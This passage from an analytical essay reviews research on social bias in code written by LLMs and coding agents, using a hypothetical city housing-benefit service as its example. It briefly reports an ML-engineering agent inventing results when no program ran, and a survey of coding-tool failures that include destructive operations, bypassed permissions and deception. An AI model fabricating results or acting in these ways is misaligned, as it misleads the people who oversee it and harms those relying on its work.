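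The evidence is weaker for Rabbi and colleagues' claim that the requirements engineer is the most important role. The score was 35.95% for the developer alone, 36.97% with an architect added, 33.07% with a requirements engineer added, and 20.78% with both. Neither role made a clear difference on its own, and removing either one from the three-role team had a similar effect. The difference between 36.97% and 33.07% could easily be due to chance.

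The requirements document may help only if somebody turns it into a design that the developer can follow. The improvement may instead come from the extra rounds of review that a bigger team allows. The researchers report no analysis of what the requirements documents contained about gender or age, which would help decide between these explanations.

The lower score without a tester could also be due to chance, but there is other evidence that tests can contain bias. In *FairCoder*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 11 models write both functions and test cases. Nine of the 11, including GPT-4o, had worse fairness scores for the test cases than for the functions. For instance, when asked for a test case of someone at high risk of HIV, models often invented a Black man. In the housing case, a tester agent might invent only applicants with regular wages and a mobile number. The program could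 then pass every test and still fail for other applicants.

Telling the agents "You should consider fairness to avoid social bias" did not help. The score was 25.42% when only the requirements role received this instruction, 25.00% when only the architect did, 30.54% for only the developer, 30.93% for only the tester and 31.06% for all four. None of these is clearly different from 24.49%. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that no agent acts on fairness when every agent is responsible for it, but this is unlikely to be the cause, because the scores were almost as high when only the developer or only the tester had the instruction.

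### Whether education and employment status should count

The benchmark treats education and employment status as protected in the same way as race, which is questionable. A hospital has good reason to hire only doctors with medical degrees, and a benefit for unemployed people has to depend on employment status. The paper's list of relevant attributes includes education for occupations, employee status for social benefits and age for licences. Rabbi and colleagues do not say whether the tests skip an attribute in the tasks that need it. If the tests don't skip it, some of the programs labelled as biased are correct.

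This hardly affects the finding that individual models can write badly biased code. GPT-3.5 failed the test for race in 19% of its programs and the test for gender in 21%, and few of the tasks could justify using either attribute.

It matters much more for the results about teams. The full team's programs were less often biased than the lone developer's on employment status (12% against 21%) and education (14% against 20%). They were slightly less often biased on gender, but slightly more often on race, religion, age and marital status. About nine of the team's programs were biased on race, compared with about three of the lone developer's. The benefit of a team therefore comes mostly from employment status and education, the two attributes whose status as protected is most doubtful.

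Removing the requirements engineer also had mixed effects. The share of programs biased on employment status rose from 11% to 24%, while the share biased on race fell slightly. Removing the architect had a much bigger effect on gender bias, raising the share of affected programs from 3.5% to 14.6%. The experiment is good evidence that more work before coding leads to fewer unneeded conditions in the code, but weak evidence that this work protects people from racial or religious discrimination.

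### Naming the attributes that should not count

If a general instruction to be fair does not work, a specific one might. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, compared four ways of telling a model which attributes to use:

- The model must use all the attributes in a list.
- The model may choose from the list.
- The model first says which attributes it would want, then sees the list and chooses.
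- The researchers explain what a protected attribute is and name one, such as sex, before the model chooses.

GPT-4o wrote 100 programs for each setting. The programs judged people's credit risk, predicted whether they earn over $50,000 a year, or predicted whether they will reoffend. The researchers then ran the programs on real records, changing one attribute at a time. When the instruction was to use everything, 62% of the credit programs were biased on sex. The table shows the main results for the other three instructions.

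| Task and attribute tested | Model chooses from the list | Model names attributes first | Prompt names the protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, sex | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| Income, age | 99% | 93% | 0% |
| Income, sex | 78% | 36% | 0% |
| Income, marital status | 93% | 87% | 0% |
| Reoffending, age | 82% | 86% | 0% |
| Reoffending, sex | 74% | 58% | 0% |
| Reoffending, race | 7% | 80% | 0% |

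Gemini's results were similar to GPT-4o's when it chose from the list. Letting GPT-4o choose freely was unreliable. When it began by listing the attributes to use, bias on sex fell, but bias on race in the reoffending task rose from 7% to 80%. Naming the protected attribute brought the bias score to zero in every case.

The zeros depend on Chen and colleagues' definition of bias, which counts a program as biased only if changing the attribute changes the result for more than 10% of the people in the data. They took an upper limit of 20% for this threshold from the US four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the reference group's. They regarded effects on a few per cent of people as noise. They acknowledge that no theory determines the threshold.

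The argument about noise is weak, because the prompt required programs that always give the same answer to the same input. If changing only a person's sex changes the result, sex must have caused the change. In a city with 5,000 applicants, a program could decide 400 cases (8%) by sex and still count as unbiased. Rabbi and colleagues count any difference as bias, so the scores in the two papers are not comparable.

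Chen and colleagues also tried four remedies that start from letting the model choose. Showing GPT-4o three example programs with reasons for using or avoiding the protected attribute was the most reliable, reducing the score to 7% or less for every attribute. These reasons named the protected attribute, so this is partly the same remedy as naming it in the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasons without examples reduced bias on sex in the income task from 78% to 5%, but bias on age only from 99% to 89%. The model seems better at ruling out sex than age, so a specification should not leave the use of age to the model.

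Examples without reasons helped less. A team of agents that was given the bias measurements and revised the code brought most bias scores close to zero, but left 47% of the income programs biased on age. Giving GPT-4o web search reduced bias on marital status from 93% to 22% but raised bias on age in the reoffending task from 82% to 100%, so it could not replace any of these remedies.

Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, found a similar pattern in programs that train a machine learning model, which the city would need if it wanted to predict fraud from past cases. They tested ten code-generating models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven datasets. The generated programs gave the machine learning model a sensitive attribute as an input in about 88% of cases. When the same code-generating models wrote plain rules instead, the rules used a sensitive attribute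 in about 59% of cases.

The models usually left out irrelevant attributes such as favourite colour, so they were not just using every attribute available. The next table shows how four of the models responded to increasingly specific instructions.

| Model | No instruction | "Avoid biased code" | "Do not use sensitive attributes" | Instruction lists the attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.1% | 85.7% | 57.1% | 4.2% |
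| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.7% | 74.3% | 38.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.2% | 82.9% | 58.6% | 9.3% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 98.8% | 97.1% | 91.3% | 76.2% |

The column headings shorten the instructions. When the instruction listed the sensitive attributes, the three larger models used them in fewer than one in ten cases. These models also recognised sensitive attributes in finished code fairly well, so a lack of knowledge was not the main difficulty. This is a strong reason for the city to write "Sex, age and marital status shall not affect the decision" instead of "The system shall be fair".

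Leaving out an attribute such as sex does not guarantee a fair result. The income data used by Chen and colleagues include a field recording whether someone is a husband or a wife, so a program could ignore sex and still treat men and women differently. Bui and colleagues did not test for such proxies either. They also measured only which inputs a program uses, so their percentages indicate a risk of discrimination, not how often the trained models would discriminate.

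### The Fairness Monitor Agent

Rabbi and colleagues built a system, the Fairness Monitor Agent, that lists the permitted attributes automatically. One agent turns the task into a requirements document, and a second labels each attribute as required or restricted. The developer agent uses those labels to write the program. Other agents then check that the program works, look for restricted attributes in the code and rewrite it if necessary. They repeat this up to three times, without access to the results of the researchers' bias tests.

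The developer again used GPT-3.5, and its first programs were biased in 48.40% of the 343 tasks. This share fell to 27.99% after one round of repair, 21.87% after two and 16.91% after three. A measure of whether the programs used the right attributes rose from 75.80% to 83.97%, so the repairs did not reduce bias just by removing useful conditions. The earlier method in *Bias Unveiled* could reduce bias by a similar proportion, but it gave the model the results of the bias tests, which most teams would not have.

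The results do not establish Rabbi and colleagues' conclusion that preventing bias early works better than repairing it later. According to their discussion, the 48.40% already includes the effect of marking the attributes, while FlowGen's lone developer scored 35.95% without any marking. Because the prompts differed, this comparison does not prove that marking is useless, but it is no evidence that marking alone is enough. Most of the measured improvement came during repair, although the repairs relied on the marks. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to run the same system with and without the marking.

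The system restricts every attribute that the task does not explicitly require. This is a sensible default for religion in a decision about housing benefit, but it works less well when the task description has little detail. The journalist task's description lists no attributes, so a literal reading of the rule would restrict even the person's degree subject. The agent has to use its own assumptions about journalists to decide which attributes are relevant, which is the kind of guessing that the marking was supposed to prevent.

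The rule can also exclude attributes that should count. If a task asks who may have a driving licence and does not mention age, a strict reading makes age a restricted attribute, and the program could give a licence to a child. If the city's specification says "calculate the benefit" without mentioning the supplement for disabled tenants, the agent may treat disability as restricted, and those tenants would lose the supplement.

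Rabbi and colleagues accept this risk because they expect a missing attribute to cause a visible error that later steps can repair. But only someone who knows about the supplement would notice that it is missing. The agent that checks for fairness uses the same list, so it would flag a correct rule about disability as a violation and ask for its removal.

The rule also misses a proxy that the task requires. The benchmark lists years of service as relevant to social benefits, and older people tend to have served longer. A program that requires 20 years of service would exclude nearly everyone under 35, but it would still pass the test for age because that test leaves years of service unchanged.

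The number of programs that remained biased depends on how bias is defined. After three rounds, 58 programs still failed, 57 of them for employment status. Rabbi and colleagues think the reviewing agent wrongly accepts employment status because it is closely related to income. They may be right, but the benchmark lists employee status as relevant for its 51 tasks about social benefits, and the reviewer may have been correct to accept it in some of these. The paper does not say which tasks the 57 programs came from.

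The city could give a system like this a specification that lists the permitted data and the exceptions. The marking agent could then copy the city's choices instead of making its own, and a caseworker could check the list without reading any code.

### Fairer-looking code with the same results

Sometimes a program has to use a protected attribute to check whether it works equally well for everyone. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, tested this with AIDE and MLZero, two agents that build machine learning systems on their own. The agents had to build a system that detects skin cancer in photographs equally well on light and dark skin. Each agent ran seven times with each of four instructions.

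More specific instructions changed the code that the AIDE agent wrote. When the agent was told only to be fair across skin tones, none of its seven programs read the skin-tone data. When the instruction included a measure of fairness, three of seven programs tracked it and tried to improve it. When the instruction also suggested methods, all seven did. MLZero's code changed less, and only two of its seven programs adjusted for skin tone under the most detailed instruction.

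However, the systems were no fairer when the researchers tested them on a separate set of photographs. The programs often gave more weight to images of rarer skin tones, but their predictions for the darkest skin were still often close to guessing. Human-written programs were more accurate and fairer. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1, and newer models might do better.

The city should therefore not accept code as evidence that a system meets a fairness requirement. If it built a fraud model, it would have to measure wrongful accusations on cases the agent had never seen. It also could not rely on the agent's own report. In some of AIDE's early runs, before the researchers fixed a bug, no program ran successfully, but the agent still reported invented results.

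### Newer models

Rabbi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for all their experiments with teams and with the Fairness Monitor Agent, which was long outdated when their paper appeared in May 2026. A current model might leave out irrelevant attributes even without a requirements document, or follow one much more closely. No published study appears to have repeated the role experiments with a leading 2026 model or with a coding agent such as Claude Code or Kiro.

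Models that reason before answering are the most likely to behave differently. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with and without reasoning on tasks about hiring, college admission and medical treatment. The prompts did not mention fairness. Reasoning reduced the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40%, which seems to contradict Rabbi and colleagues' finding that step-by-step prompts had a harmful effect.

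Part of this improvement may reflect worse code, because a program with no working rule about gender counts as unbiased even if it is useless. The four models whose bias fell most also had the largest falls in code quality, as measured by an automatic checker. With Llama 2 13B, for example, the share of biased programs fell from 80% to 18%, and the quality score from 0.80 to 0.27. Among the other five models, the average share of biased programs fell only from 61% to 56%.

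Sun and colleagues also found that a model could write biased code even when its reasoning was fair. In one case, the reasoning included a reminder not to disadvantage any group, but the program gave an extra point to men and to applicants from minorities. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed the bias, so the city would need to test the program as well.

### From the specification to the people who use the software

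Removing the agent that writes the requirements does not test how a developer agent responds to a biased requirement. To test this directly, researchers could give the same coding agent several versions of the housing specification and compare the finished services. One version might contain no mention of age, another a requirement that age must not affect the amount, and a third the rule that skips the optional questions for applicants over 70.

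Under the third specification, the form never shows a 74-year-old the question about disability costs, so the application records none. The function that calculates the benefit then treats the 74-year-old like a 69-year-old with no disability costs. The function would pass a test that changes only age, because the harm happens earlier, in the form. To detect it, testers have to fill in the whole form as two people with the same needs and different ages.

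Even that would not show how many tenants lose money, because caseworkers might notice the missing costs and phone the applicant. Some applicants would appeal, while others would never know they could have received more. No published study appears to have followed a biased specification into software in real use and measured what happened to the people who depended on it.

Public reports of failures do little to fill this gap. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) reviewed 16,586 user-reported issues with AI coding tools and models and confirmed 547 safety failures. The main kinds were ignored constraints, destructive operations, bypassed permissions and deception. Biased code was not among them, but it may not be rare, because the reports come from developers, who quickly notice a deleted database but may never hear about a tenant who received too little.
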